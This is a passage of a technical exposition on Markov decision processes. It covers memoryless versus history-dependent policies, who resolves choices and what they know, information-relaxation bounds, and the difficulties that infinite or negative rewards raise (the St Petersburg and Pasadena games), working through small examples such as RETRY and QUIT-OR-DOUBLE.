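Whether memoryless policies can always approach the maximum is a separate question. Batz and colleagues cite Puterman's textbook for a positive answer when the maximum is finite in every state, but they leave the case of infinite maxima open. No finite total is within a finite distance of infinity, so approaching an infinite maximum means that the supremum over memoryless policies is also infinite.

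Verscht and colleagues have since proved a version of this for processes with target states, where the process stops and collects a single reward on arrival. Their method reduces the infinite MDP to finite ones. Fix a starting state $s_0$, a depth $k$, and any policy $\sigma$, however much memory it uses.

1. Keep only the states that the process can reach from $s_0$ in at most $k$ steps. Finite branching makes this a finite set. Redirect every transition that leaves the set to a new dead state, which earns nothing.
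2. Let $\sigma$ act in this finite MDP for $k$ steps and then continue in any way. It earns at least what it earned in its first $k$ steps in the original MDP.
3. In a finite MDP, some memoryless policy earns at least as much as this.
4. Use that memoryless policy in the original MDP, with arbitrary actions in the states outside the finite set. Every history that earned a reward in the finite MDP has the same probability and reward here. Other histories can only add to the total.
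5. So for every $k$, some memoryless policy earns at least what $\sigma$ earns in its first $k$ steps. As $k$ grows, those amounts increase to the expected total of $\sigma$, so the supremum over memoryless policies is at least $V_\sigma(s_0)$. This holds whether the total is finite or infinite.

Step 3 is to prove that some lottery over memoryless policies reaches every target with at least the probability that $\sigma$ does. Suppose there were no such lottery. We could then use a standard theorem about separating convex sets to attach a non-negative weight to each target so that $\sigma$ has a higher expected weight than every memoryless policy. This is impossible because the weights are themselves a reward, and memoryless policies are known to be enough for a single reward in a finite MDP. When there is only one total reward to compare, at least one policy in the lottery must earn at least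 the lottery's average.

The theorem assumes finitely many actions, finitely many possible next states for each action, and non-negative rewards, which may be infinite. It holds for each starting state separately, and it also covers several objectives at once if we allow lotteries over memoryless policies. Verscht and colleagues have verified all their theorems in Lean.

Batz and colleagues asked about rewards in any state, which a run can collect repeatedly. The same cut works for these rewards. Steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 don't depend on where the rewards are, so we only need step 3 for a finite MDP with rewards in any state.

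Suppose first that all the rewards in the finite MDP are finite, and discount them by multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\lambda^t$ for some $\lambda < 1$. With discounting, a finite MDP has a memoryless policy that is best from every state. There are only finitely many memoryless policies, so one of them is best for every $\lambda$ in some sequence that tends to 1. Along this sequence, the discounted total of every policy rises to its undiscounted total, which may be infinite. The memoryless policy is therefore also best without discounting.

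If the process can reach a state with infinite reward, some memoryless policy reaches it with positive probability and therefore has infinite expected reward. So under our default conventions, memoryless policies approach the maximum expected reward from any given starting state, even if that maximum is infinite.

### One policy for all starting states

The memoryless policy from the cut depends on the starting state and on $k$. There may be no single memoryless policy that is close to the maximum in every state, and QUIT-OR-DOUBLE is an example. A memoryless policy that quits at some stage $i$ earns $2^i - 1$ there, which is 1 less than the maximum. One that never quits earns 0 everywhere. So every memoryless policy falls short by at least 1 in some state, although the maximum is finite in every state.

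Memory does help here. A policy that remembers its starting stage can double $m$ times and then quit, and it falls short by only $2^{-m}$ wherever it starts, which is less than a thousandth when $m = 10$.

Memoryless policies do better if we measure closeness as a share of the maximum. Suppose a policy doubles before stage $N$ and quits from stage $N$ onwards. Starting at stage $i$, it earns $2^i(1 - 2^{-N})$ if $i < N$ and $2^i(1 - 2^{-i})$ if $i \ge N$, so it earns at least a share $1 - 2^{-N}$ of the maximum in every state.

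When there are countably many states and the maximum expected reward is finite in each of them, then for any share below 1, one memoryless policy earns at least that share of the maximum in every state. Ornstein (1969) proved this in *On the existence of stationary optimal strategies*, taking up a question that came out of Blackwell's 1967 article on positive dynamic programming. Frid (1970), in *On a problem of D. Blackwell from the theory of dynamic programming*, gives a version for general state spaces, where for any chosen probability distribution over the states, a memoryless policy earns the required share in all states except a set of probability 0. Dubins and Sudderth (1977), in *On the Adequacy of Stationary Plans for Gambling Problems*, still described a similar question as open for general gambling problems, where the state is a gambler's fortune and the actions are the available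 bets.

If the maximum is bounded, a result about shares also gives closeness in absolute terms. When the maximum is at most $B$ in every state, a memoryless policy that earns at least a share $1 - \varepsilon/B$ of it everywhere falls short by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere. In LATER-IS-BETTER, where $B = 1$, the policy that stops at every stage from 99 onwards is within 0.01 of the maximum from every starting stage.

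## Who resolves each choice, and what they know

As we saw with RETRY, whether the minimum or the maximum matters depends on who picks the actions. What that person knows matters too. So far every policy could use the whole history of the process and nothing else, but the person picking the actions may know more or less than that.

### Helpers and opponents

Computer scientists call the resolution of choices angelic if whoever picks the actions is on our side, and demonic if they work against us. An angelic resolution maximises the total when it is something we want and minimises it when it is a cost. A demonic resolution does the opposite. The total in RETRY is a cost, so its angelic value is 2 and its demonic value is 3.

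The best case is sometimes the minimum. According to lecture slides from the Technical University of Munich, the minimum probability of reaching a set of states is the best case if the states are undesirable and we control the actions, but the worst case if they are desirable and we don't.

| | We pick the actions | Someone else picks them |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, or a good outcome | maximum | minimum |
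| Cost, or a bad outcome | minimum | maximum |

The angelic value is the right one for planning. *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking* describes its use in robotics, where the choices are the robot's possible movements and planning means finding the policy that best completes the tasks safely.

The demonic value is a guarantee that holds however the choices are resolved. In *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (2024), a program counts as correct only if its distribution of outcomes meets the specification for every way an adversary could resolve the choices. The guarantee is useful even when there is no real adversary. For example, if we know nothing about how a computer interleaves its processes, the demonic value is the strongest bound we can prove.

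Sometimes nobody picks the actions. Katoen lists abstraction as one use of choice, where we shrink a model by merging similar states and replacing some of the probabilities with a choice. The original model's value lies between the smaller model's minimum and maximum, so we want both. If we pick some of the actions and an opponent picks the others, the model is a stochastic game, like the one between Even and Odd.

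### Choosing before and after the coin

Someone tosses a fair coin, and a player names a side and earns 1 if it matches. If the player has to name the side before the toss, either guess is right with probability 1/2, so a helper and an opponent both produce an expected reward of 1/2. If the player names it after seeing the coin, a helper always earns 1, and an opponent names the other side and earns 0. Write $[g=c]$ for the reward from guess $g$ when the coin shows $c$. For the helper, the two orders give

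$$\max_g \sum_c \tfrac12\,[g=c] = \tfrac12 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_c \tfrac12 \max_g\,[g=c] = 1.$$

*A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* uses the same game. An adversary who moves after the toss can produce a match with any probability from 0 to 1, for example by naming the visible side with probability 0.3. An adversary who moves first always produces a match with probability 1/2.

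Now suppose the player names a side after the toss, but the coin is hidden under a cup. The value is 1/2 again.

| When the player guesses | Helper | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After the toss, coin visible | 1 | 0 |
| After the toss, coin hidden | 1/2 | 1/2 |

What the chooser knows matters, not when they choose. The execution tree doesn't show whether the coin is visible or hidden, since it has the same two nodes after the toss in both cases.

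*Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026) studies programs whose adversary must fix every decision in advance, knowing only the program. In effect, the adversary writes a list of decisions, and the program reads the next one at each choice. The adversary therefore gains nothing if the guess is moved to after the toss.

The list can still leak information if the branches use different numbers of entries. Suppose that after heads the program makes an extra, irrelevant choice before the guess. It then reads the guess from the second entry after heads but from the first after tails. A list that begins "tails, heads" therefore gives the correct guess every time, although the adversary never sees the coin.

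### Resolving chance in advance

One way to estimate a value is to draw all the chance outcomes first, find the best actions for those outcomes, and average the results over many draws. Each draw leaves a problem without chance, which is usually much easier to solve. But the average can differ from the true value, because the actions in each draw are chosen with knowledge of future outcomes.

In RETRY, let $G$ be the number of the first try that would succeed, so $G = k$ with probability $1/2^k$. Someone who knows $G$ keeps trying if $G$ is at most 3 and otherwise pays at once, at a cost of $\min(G, 3)$. The average is

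$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac14 \cdot 3 = 1.75,$$

which is below the true minimum of 2. To run up the highest cost, this person lets all the failures happen and pays just before the try that would have succeeded. That costs $G - 1 + 3$, which averages 4, while the true maximum is 3.

The minimum for RETRY's tree at depth 3 was also 1.75. Both calculations charge for at most three tries, the tree because it stops at depth 3 and the advance calculation because a person who knows $G$ never spends more than the price of paying. If paying cost 4, the tree's value would still be 1.75, but the advance value would be 1.875.

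Resolving chance in advance always errs in the same direction. Let $R(\sigma, \omega)$ be the total reward of policy $\sigma$ when the chance outcomes are $\omega$. For every policy $\sigma$ and every $\omega$,

$$R(\sigma, \omega) \le \sup_\tau R(\tau, \omega).$$

Averaging over $\omega$ preserves the inequality. The right-hand side doesn't depend on $\sigma$, so it also bounds the best policy:

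$$\sup_\sigma \mathbb{E}\big[R(\sigma, \omega)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_\tau R(\tau, \omega)\Big].$$

The average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the averages. Reversing the signs shows that the average of the minima is at most the minimum of the averages. For RETRY, the four numbers are 1.75 ≤ 2 ≤ 3 ≤ 4. If the values are finite, a policy attains the average of the maxima or minima only if it is best for almost every $\omega$. No policy for RETRY meets this condition, because the cheapest first action is to try when $G$ is 1 or 2 and to pay when $G$ is 4 or more.

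### A bound on the best policy

Brown, Smith and Sun (2010) make practical use of this inequality in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*. They call a policy nonanticipative if each action depends only on what the decision-maker knows at the time. Dropping this requirement allows more policies, so the optimum cannot get worse.

This bound helps when a problem is too large to solve exactly. Simulating a plausible policy shows what we can achieve, and the advance value limits how much better any other policy could be. If the two numbers are close, we can stop looking for a better policy. One example is a stock-ordering problem with ten periods. Solving it exactly would require about $10^{12}$ separate optimisations, but when demands and prices are known in advance, each simulated scenario is a small problem with no randomness.

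The bound can be poor. Brown and Smith (2022), in a tutorial review with the same title, compute it for stock problems small enough to solve exactly. In one of them, each unit costs 2 to order and average demand totals 124 units over five periods.

| Demand | Optimal cost | Advance bound | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson (varies little) | 293.94 | 248 | 84% |
| Geometric (varies a lot) | 607.14 | 248 | 41% |

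Someone who knows the demand orders exactly that amount, so the average cost is 2 · 124 = 248, however much demand varies. The bound leaves out the entire cost of uncertainty. In a second problem, where prices change over time, the bounds were 94% and 65% of the optimum.

Brown and colleagues tighten the bound by adding a penalty for using advance knowledge. The penalty must not, on average, lower the reward of a nonanticipative policy, or the bound would be invalid. To construct the penalty, we estimate the value of each state, then correct each step's reward by the difference between the estimate for the state reached and the average estimate over the states the step could have reached.

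For RETRY, suppose we estimate *start* at $c$ and *done* at 0. The average estimate after a try is $c/2$. With the correction, a failed try has cost $1 - c/2$ and a successful one has cost $1 + c/2$. A policy that sees only the past still has an average cost of 1 per try, so its expected total is unchanged. The better the estimate, the less someone gains from knowing $G$.

| Estimate for *start* | Failed try | Successful try | Lower bound on the minimum |
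|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 1 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.94 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With the correct estimate of 2, failures cost nothing and the one success costs 2. Trying until the job is done therefore costs 2 whatever $G$ is, so knowing $G$ doesn't help. Brown and colleagues prove that correct estimates remove the advantage of advance knowledge in every problem with finitely many periods. The true values are what we want to find, so we can't use them as estimates in practice, but rough estimates often do well. In the stock problems, a penalty based only on the current period's costs raised the bound to at least 98% of the optimum in all four cases.

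### Why the advance value isn't the value

The advance value is a bound on what policies can achieve, and in general no policy achieves it. A more basic objection to treating it as the value of an MDP is that the MDP doesn't determine it. Brown and Smith note that the same problem can have different bounds depending on how we write down its randomness.

If an MDP has two actions, and each gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, its maximal expected reward is 1/2. We can simulate this MDP in several ways.

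- One coin decides which of the two actions wins. Exactly one of them always does, so the advance value is 1.
- Each action has its own coin. At least one of them wins with probability 3/4, so the advance value is 3/4.
- One coin decides whether both actions win or both lose. The advance value is 1/2.

All of these have the same transition probabilities and execution tree. To compute an advance value, we have to specify what would have happened under the action not taken, and an MDP doesn't include that information.

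A modeler can also make this mistake without noticing. Hartmanns, Hermanns and Krčál (2016), in *Schedulers are no Prophets*, investigate it in systems with random delays, where policies can base a choice on when future random events will occur. Verification then gives results that are too pessimistic, because no real opponent could know these times in advance.

*A Hierarchy of Scheduler Classes for Stochastic Automata* (D'Argenio, Gerhold and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which two timers start together and each runs for a random time between 0 and 1. Before either runs out, a policy has to bet on which will run out first. The usual definition of such models draws both running times when the timers start and stores them in the state. A policy that sees the state therefore wins with probability 1 if it is chosen to maximize the chance of winning, and with probability 0 if it is chosen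 to minimize it. Policies that can't see the stored times win with probability exactly 1/2.

In another of their examples, only one timer has started when the policy chooses. A policy that sees how long that timer will run bets on it if the time is at most 1/2 and against it otherwise, and wins with probability 3/4.

The value of 1 in the first example is the correct maximum for the model as written. The problem is that the state includes something nobody can know yet. D'Argenio and colleagues fix this by hiding the stored times from the policies and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

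### Too little information

Rolling back the tree can overstate the expected reward when the policy can't use the full history. In the example of the coin under the cup, the tree has two nodes after the toss, heads and tails. Rolling back picks the best guess at each node, so both nodes and the root get the value 1. But a player who can't tell the nodes apart has to make the same guess at both, and earns 1/2 on average.

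In general, suppose that nodes $h_1, h_2, \dots$ have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ and look alike to the player, and that action $a$ is worth $q(h_i, a)$ at node $h_i$. Then

$$\max_a \sum_i p_i\, q(h_i, a) \le \sum_i p_i \max_a q(h_i, a).$$

This is the same inequality as for advance resolution. The player can achieve only the left side, but rolling back node by node computes the right side, so it overstates the maximum and understates the minimum. The proof that rolling back gives the optimum needed a separate plan for each branch, which the player doesn't have here.

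Remembering the past can help even in a small finite model when a policy doesn't see the full state. D'Argenio and colleagues show that memoryless policies are enough to reach a goal with the best probability if they see the full state, including the stored times, but not always if those times are hidden. In one example, the history shows which of two timers has already run out, and a policy that remembers this always reaches the goal. A policy that sees only the present reading of the timers reaches it with probability 1/2, because both readings are the same.

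One remedy is to roll back a different tree, whose nodes are the player's beliefs. A belief is the probability of each hidden state given everything the player has seen. Suppose the player with the covered coin can ask for hints before guessing. Each hint is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and lowers the prize by 0.1.

With no hint, the player believes in heads with probability 1/2, and guessing is worth 0.5. After one hint, the player believes in the indicated side with probability 0.8, and guessing is worth 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.72. A second hint agrees with the first with probability 0.68 and raises the belief to about 0.94. Otherwise it returns the belief to 1/2. Overall, a guess after two hints is still right with probability 0.8, but the prize has fallen to 0.8, so the guess is worth only 0.64. Asking for a third hint when the first two disagree raises this to 0.69,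 which is still below 0.72, so the player should ask once and then guess. The value of 0.72 is correct because two nodes with the same belief and the same prize have the same best action.

But even a finite MDP has infinitely many possible beliefs. In the extreme case, the player sees nothing and has to fix the whole sequence of actions in advance. Chatterjee and Doyen recall in *Stochastic Processes with Expected Stopping Time* that, in general, no algorithm can even approximate the best probability of reaching a target in such blind MDPs.

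### When tossing a coin helps the decision-maker

Randomising over deterministic policies can't improve a single expected reward if the player is allowed to use each of those policies on its own. A player with no memory may not be allowed to use them all.

Suppose a driver passes two identical crossings and earns 1 only by going straight on at the first and turning at the second. A driver who can't remember the first crossing and doesn't randomise does the same thing at both and earns 0. Tossing a fair coin at each crossing earns 1/4 on average. The coin tosses are equivalent to a lottery over plans that includes "straight on, then turn", which this driver couldn't follow on purpose.

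With full information, randomising becomes useful when we want several expected rewards at once. Verscht and colleagues give the example of a robot five units from its goal. A fast step moves it two units with a 0.3 risk of breaking, and a slow step moves it one unit with a 0.05 risk. The robot starts with five units of time and uses one per step. Reaching the goal counts as a success even if the robot breaks on that step, so it should always take a fast step when it is two units away.

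A deterministic policy here is a list of steps to take until the robot breaks or arrives. Three of these lists are Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy, randomised or not, does better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

| Steps | Probability of reaching the goal | Expected time left |
|---|---|---|
| slow, slow, slow, fast | 0.857 | 1.290 |
| fast, slow, fast | 0.665 | 2.635 |
| fast, fast, fast | 0.490 | 2.810 |

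For the middle list, the robot survives the first two steps with probability 0.7 · 0.95 = 0.665 and then can't fail. It always takes the first step, takes the second with probability 0.7 and the third with probability 0.665, so it uses 2.365 units of time on average and has 2.635 left. The time left counts even when the robot breaks, so taking the risky step early raises the average. With the order "slow, fast, fast", the robot reaches the goal equally often but has only 2.385 units left on average.

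The lists also show why no deterministic policy meets the earlier target, a success probability of 0.74 together with 2.09 units of time. Any list with a fast step before the last step succeeds with probability at most 0.7, which is too low. Any list without one leaves at most 1.29 units of time, which is also too low. The coin toss that meets the target picks the safest list with probability 0.4 and the middle one with probability 0.6. This gives

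$$0.4 \cdot 0.857 + 0.6 \cdot 0.665 \approx 0.742, \qquad 0.4 \cdot 1.290 + 0.6 \cdot 2.635 \approx 2.097.$$

These are averages over many journeys. On each journey the robot follows one of the two lists, so someone who sends it out only once may not care much for the mixture.

To find the lists worth mixing, Verscht and colleagues combine the objectives into a single reward by giving each a weight. Suppose reaching the goal is worth $w$ units of time. If $w$ is below 1, the best list is "fast, fast, fast". Between 1 and about 7 it is the middle list, and above that the safest one. For each $w$ we are maximising one expected reward, so a deterministic policy is enough. At $w \approx 7$ the safest and the middle list are tied, and so is every mixture of them, including the one that meets the target. We can therefore use the weights to find the lists to mix, but we still have to work out the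 coin's probability from the target.

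## Negative rewards, infinite totals and runs that never finish

By default, we assume that rewards are never negative, and we allow expected totals to be infinite. If we required totals to be finite, some very simple programs would have no expected running time. Allowing negative rewards can make the three definitions give different answers or no answer.

### A walk that always returns

A walker starts at 0 on a line and tosses a fair coin before each step to decide whether to move one place left or right. Each step earns a reward of −1 until the walker is back at 0.

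Let $h$ be the probability that the walker ever reaches the place immediately to the left of its current one. The next step goes there with probability 1/2. Otherwise the walker is two places away and must get one place further left twice, which has probability $h^2$, so $h = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 h^2$. The only solution is $h = 1$. The same holds for moving right, so the walker returns to 0 with probability 1.

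Now let $t$ be the expected number of steps needed to gain that one place. The same reasoning gives

$$t = 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2t = 1 + t.$$

No finite number solves this equation, so $t$ is infinite, and so is the expected return time. The probability of a long absence falls too slowly for the expected return time to be finite. The walker is still away after 100 steps with probability 8%, and after 10,000 steps with probability 0.8%. If we cut the tree at those depths, the expected cost is about 16 and 160 respectively, and it grows with the square root of the depth.

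This walk is the program that Batz and colleagues have in mind when they allow infinite totals. Requiring every total to be finite would exclude the walk and also models in which it is only an option. Suppose RETRY had a third action that finishes the job by such a walk. The minimum would still be 2, because policies can avoid that action, but some policies would have infinite totals.

A drawback of allowing infinite expected totals is that two of them can't be ranked. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until the first head and wins $2^n$ if it comes on toss $n$. Each possible toss adds 1 to the expected total, which is therefore infinite. The philosopher Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game pays 1 more for every outcome, but its expected total is also infinite. Colyvan proposed taking the difference in payoff for each outcome and averaging those differences, which gives 1 in favour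 of the Petrograd game.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes two games that this method cannot compare. One adds a free St Petersburg game as a bonus if the first head comes on toss 2, the other if it comes on toss 3. The first game is better, since its bonus is twice as likely. But the difference in value between the games is plus infinity on one outcome and minus infinity on another, and these have no sum.

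### Rewards of both signs

Negative rewards cause the same trouble in much simpler processes. Suppose a process alternates between states $a$ and $b$, earning 1 when it leaves $a$ and losing 1 when it leaves $b$. Starting from $a$, its running total is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which has no limit. The Bellman equations are $v(a) = 1 + v(b)$ and $v(b) = -1 + v(a)$. Any pair of numbers with $v(a) = v(b) + 1$ solves them, so there is no least finite solution. If we allow minus infinity as a value, the least solution is minus infinity in both states, which makes no sense when the running total from $a$ is always 0 or 1.

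An average can fail to exist even if every run that matters ends and has a definite total. Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, demonstrate this with the Pasadena game. A player tosses a fair coin until the first head. If it comes on toss $n$, the player receives $2^n/n$ when $n$ is odd and pays $2^n/n$ when $n$ is even. There are no choices to make, and the game ends with probability 1. Toss $n$ ends the game with probability $1/2^n$, so it contributes $1/n$ to the expected total, with alternating signs. Cutting the tree after $N$ tosses keeps the first $N$ terms of

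$$1 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 - \tfrac14 + \tfrac15 - \dots$$

| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.583 | 0.646 | 0.688 | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 |

The average over runs doesn't exist. To integrate a total that can be positive or negative, we integrate its positive and negative parts separately and subtract. Here the gains contribute 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + … and the losses contribute 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + …. Both sums are infinite, so their difference is undefined.

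The sum depends on the order of its terms. If we take two losses after every gain, we get

$$1 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac14 + \tfrac13 - \tfrac16 - \tfrac18 + \dots = \tfrac12 - \tfrac14 + \tfrac16 - \tfrac18 + \dots = \tfrac12 \ln 2,$$

where the middle step subtracts from each gain the loss that follows it. Other orders give any result we like. To reach 5, add gains until the sum exceeds 5, then one loss, then gains until it exceeds 5 again, and so on. Every term gets its turn, and because the terms shrink to zero the sum settles at 5.

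The order of the tosses doesn't fix the order of the terms, because the cut trees follow the dates of the payments, and the total doesn't depend on those dates. Suppose a cashier settles the outcomes late, in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 8, 5, 10, 12 and so on, at steps 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. No payment comes before its toss, and every total has the same probability as before, but the values of the cut trees now tend to ½ ln 2.

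The Bellman equation doesn't determine the game's value either. Let $x_n$ be the payment at toss $n$ and $v(n)$ the value just before it. Then $v(n) = \tfrac12 x_n + \tfrac12 v(n+1)$. We can choose any number for $v(1)$, the value of the whole game, and the equation then gives $v(2)$, $v(3)$ and so on, so every choice yields a solution.

### When the total exists

For each run, let $G$ be the sum of its gains and $L$ the sum of the absolute values of its losses. Both always exist, though they may be infinite. These problems do not arise if at least one of $\mathbb{E}[G]$ and $\mathbb{E}[L]$ is finite. The total $G - L$ is then defined with probability 1, and its expected value is $\mathbb{E}[G] - \mathbb{E}[L]$. The expected totals of the cut trees also converge to this value, because the expected gains and losses over the first $n$ steps grow towards $\mathbb{E}[G]$ and $\mathbb{E}[L]$.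 With non-negative rewards, $L$ is 0, so the condition always holds. To define a minimum or maximum over policies, we need the condition to hold for every policy.

The average over runs is defined under a weaker condition, since only the positive or the negative part of the total has to have a finite average. But the values of the cut trees can then fail to approach the average over runs. Suppose the winner of a St Petersburg game has to hand the prize back one step later. Every finished run has a total of 0, so the average is 0. If we cut the tree after $N$ tosses, a player who wins on toss $N$ still holds the prize of $2^N$. This happens with probability $1/2^N$, so the cut tree has value 1 at every depth.

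Hartmanns and Modderman, who allow negative rewards, define an infinite sum so that it doesn't depend on the order of its terms. A number $S$ is the sum if, for every tolerance, there is a finite set of terms such that adding any finite number of further terms leaves the total within that tolerance of $S$. The Pasadena series fails this test because we can always add enough of the remaining gains to move the total by 1. Hartmanns and Modderman's series passes because the expected number of times each transition is used on the way to the goal is finite.

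### Replies from decision theory

In decision theory, the rewards represent how good each outcome is, and the question is what the game is worth to a player. Nover and Hájek argue that the theory gives no answer to this question, though it should. They reject three solutions: summing in a privileged order, allowing only finitely many outcomes, and bounding how good or bad an outcome can be.

A bound would work, because if every outcome is worth between $-B$ and $B$, neither part of the expectation exceeds $B$ in size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the bound to the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if $Y$ lies between $X$ and $Z$, some lottery between $X$ and $Z$ is exactly as good as $Y$. No such lottery would exist if $Z$ were infinitely good. But the axiom can't settle the dispute, because anyone who thinks infinite payoffs are conceivable has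 a reason to reject it.

Colyvan replied that the question of whether to play is ill-posed. Hájek and Nover rebut this in *Perplexing expectations* (2006). If the Pasadena game has no expected value, neither does any other choice that carries a chance, however tiny, of ending in one, such as a choice of restaurant.

Every payoff in the Altadena game is 1 higher than in the Pasadena game, so Altadena is plainly the better game. But Hájek and Nover (2008), in *Complex Expectations*, report Terrence Fine's result that the standard axioms are consistent with any finite values for these games. Someone could therefore obey all the axioms and still prefer the Pasadena game.

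Kenny Easwaran proposed ln 2 as the fair price because, if the number of plays is fixed in advance and large enough, the average payoff is almost certain to be close to ln 2. The number must be fixed because a player who can decide after each play whether to go on can almost certainly reach any profit, whatever the price per play. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified game to argue that this long-run average may have very little bearing on the worth of a single play. Some similar games have no such average.

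*Symmetries of Value* (Goodsell 2025) gets ln 2 without repetition, by adding axioms about symmetry. Shifting or stretching all payoffs must preserve the ranking of gambles, and reversing their signs must reverse it. The method is easiest to follow in the alternating St Petersburg game, which pays −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on. The expected payoffs of its cut trees alternate between −1 and 0. After a first toss of tails, what remains is the same game with every payoff multiplied by −2. If the game were worth more than −1/2, the remaining game would be worth less than 1, and the whole game would be worth less than ½ · (−2) + ½ · 1 = −1/2, a contradiction. Assuming that it is worth less than −1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way, so it is worth exactly −1/2.

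A longer argument that uses an axiom of continuity gives the Pasadena game a value of ln 2. Goodsell treats a gamble as only the probabilities of its outcomes, so the version with the slow cashier is also worth ln 2, although the values of its cut trees tend to ½ ln 2. Goodsell proves the new axioms are consistent and don't follow from the standard ones. The argument also assumes that any two gambles can be compared, which someone who thinks the Pasadena game has no value will probably deny.

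### Counting the runs that miss the goal

With non-negative rewards every total exists, but we still have to decide what a run should count for if it never reaches its goal. There are three conventions:

- It counts for what it collected, even if the process never ends.
- It counts as zero.
- It counts as infinite.

In WAIT-OR-STOP, waiting earns 0 and stopping earns 1. The last convention changes both the minimum and the maximum. To distinguish the other two conventions, we also need a version in which every wait earns 1.

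| Convention | Free waiting: minimum | Free waiting: maximum | Waiting earns 1: minimum | Waiting earns 1: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it collected | 0 | 1 | 1 | ∞ |
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | ∞ |
| Infinite | 1 | ∞ | 1 | ∞ |

If the rewards are costs, the zero convention can make very bad policies look best. For example, if each wait costs 1 and stopping at once also costs 1, a policy that waits forever has an infinite total cost. The convention assigns it a cost of 0, so it ranks ahead of stopping at once.

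Batz and colleagues count the reward that a run collects even if it misses the goal. According to Hartmanns and Modderman, so does Hölzl's least fixed point, which adds up rewards until the goal. They themselves count a run that misses the goal as zero, as does the partial expected reward in *Initial Algebra Correspondence under Reachability Conditions*. That paper's example, with a total reward of 4 and a partial reward of 2, has an infinite value under the third convention, which is common in probabilistic verification.

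### Stochastic shortest paths

In a stochastic shortest path problem, the aim is to reach a goal state of a finite MDP at the lowest expected cost. The simplest assumption is that every policy reaches the goal with probability 1. RETRY satisfies this assumption, but WAIT-OR-STOP doesn't.

This assumption implies that there is some $p > 0$ such that, from every state, every policy reaches the goal within $N$ steps with probability at least $p$, where $N$ is the number of states. To prove this, we start with the goal and repeatedly collect every state in which each action has a positive probability of leading to a state already collected. If this stopped before we had all the states, each remaining state would have an action that is certain to stay among the remaining ones. A policy that took those actions would never reach the goal, contrary to the assumption. So we collect every state within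 $N$ rounds, and from a state collected in round $k$, every policy has a positive probability of reaching the goal within $k$ steps.

After $kN$ steps the process is therefore unfinished with probability at most $(1-p)^k$, and the expected time to the goal is at most $N/p$. If no reward exceeds $R$ in size, the expected total gains and the expected total losses are each at most $RN/p$, so the expected total reward is finite even when some rewards are negative. The Bellman equation also has only one solution in which the goal has value 0. If $d$ is the largest difference between two such solutions, looking $N$ steps ahead shows that they differ by at most $(1-p)d$, so $d$ must be 0.

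A weaker assumption is that at least one policy reaches the goal with probability 1, and we then minimize only over such policies. For WAIT-OR-STOP this gives a minimum of 1, as the infinite convention does. We can also keep all the policies and give every step a positive cost. A policy that may never reach the goal then has infinite expected cost even without the convention. If waiting costs a millionth, the minimum equation becomes $v = \min(v + 10^{-6},\ 1)$, and its only solution is 1.

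None of this helps if every policy may fail to reach the goal, as with the robot that can break. Under the third convention, the expected cost of reaching the goal is infinite for every such policy, so we can't use it to tell good policies from bad ones. We could average over only the successful runs, but that makes the optimisation harder.

Suppose a fair coin sends a player either to the goal with a reward of $r$ or into a betting room. In the room the player may leave for the goal with no reward or take a gamble. Half the time the gamble earns 1 and the player stays in the room, and half the time the player fails for good. A policy that takes $n$ gambles and then leaves has an average over successful runs of

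$$\frac{r + n/2^n}{1 + 1/2^n}.$$

If $r = 0$, the best plan is to gamble twice, with an average of 0.4. If $r = 1$, it is to gamble three times, with an average of 1.22. So the player has to count gambles, and the right number depends on $r$, a reward the player can no longer collect. Rolling back the tree can't find this policy because it solves each branch separately.

### Discounting

Discounting multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, for a fixed number $\gamma$ with $0 \le \gamma < 1$. If no reward exceeds $R$ in size, the total of any run is at most

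$$R + \gamma R + \gamma^2 R + \dots = \frac{R}{1-\gamma}$$

in size. Gains and losses are both finite, so every total exists, whatever the signs. The process that alternates between +1 and −1 now has the total $1 - \gamma + \gamma^2 - \dots = 1/(1+\gamma)$, which is close to 1/2 when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

The same series bounds the reward lost by stopping early. The University of Alberta notes show that if rewards are between 0 and 1, those from step $H$ onwards add at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. The number of steps that brings this bound below a chosen error is called the effective horizon. For an error of 0.01, it is 66 steps if $\gamma = 0.9$ and 917 if $\gamma = 0.99$.

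The Bellman operator for discounted rewards is

$$(\Phi v)(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, v(s') \Big].$$

Let $d$ be the greatest difference between two guesses $v$ and $w$ over all states. Their averages over the next states differ by at most $d$, so the brackets differ by at most $\gamma d$. The largest bracket for $v$ then differs from the largest for $w$ by at most $\gamma d$. Each application of the operator therefore multiplies the greatest difference by at most $\gamma$, which makes the operator a contraction. The same argument works for the minimum. If $v$ and $w$ are both bounded solutions, applying the operator doesn't change them, so $d \le \gamma d$ and therefore $d = 0$.

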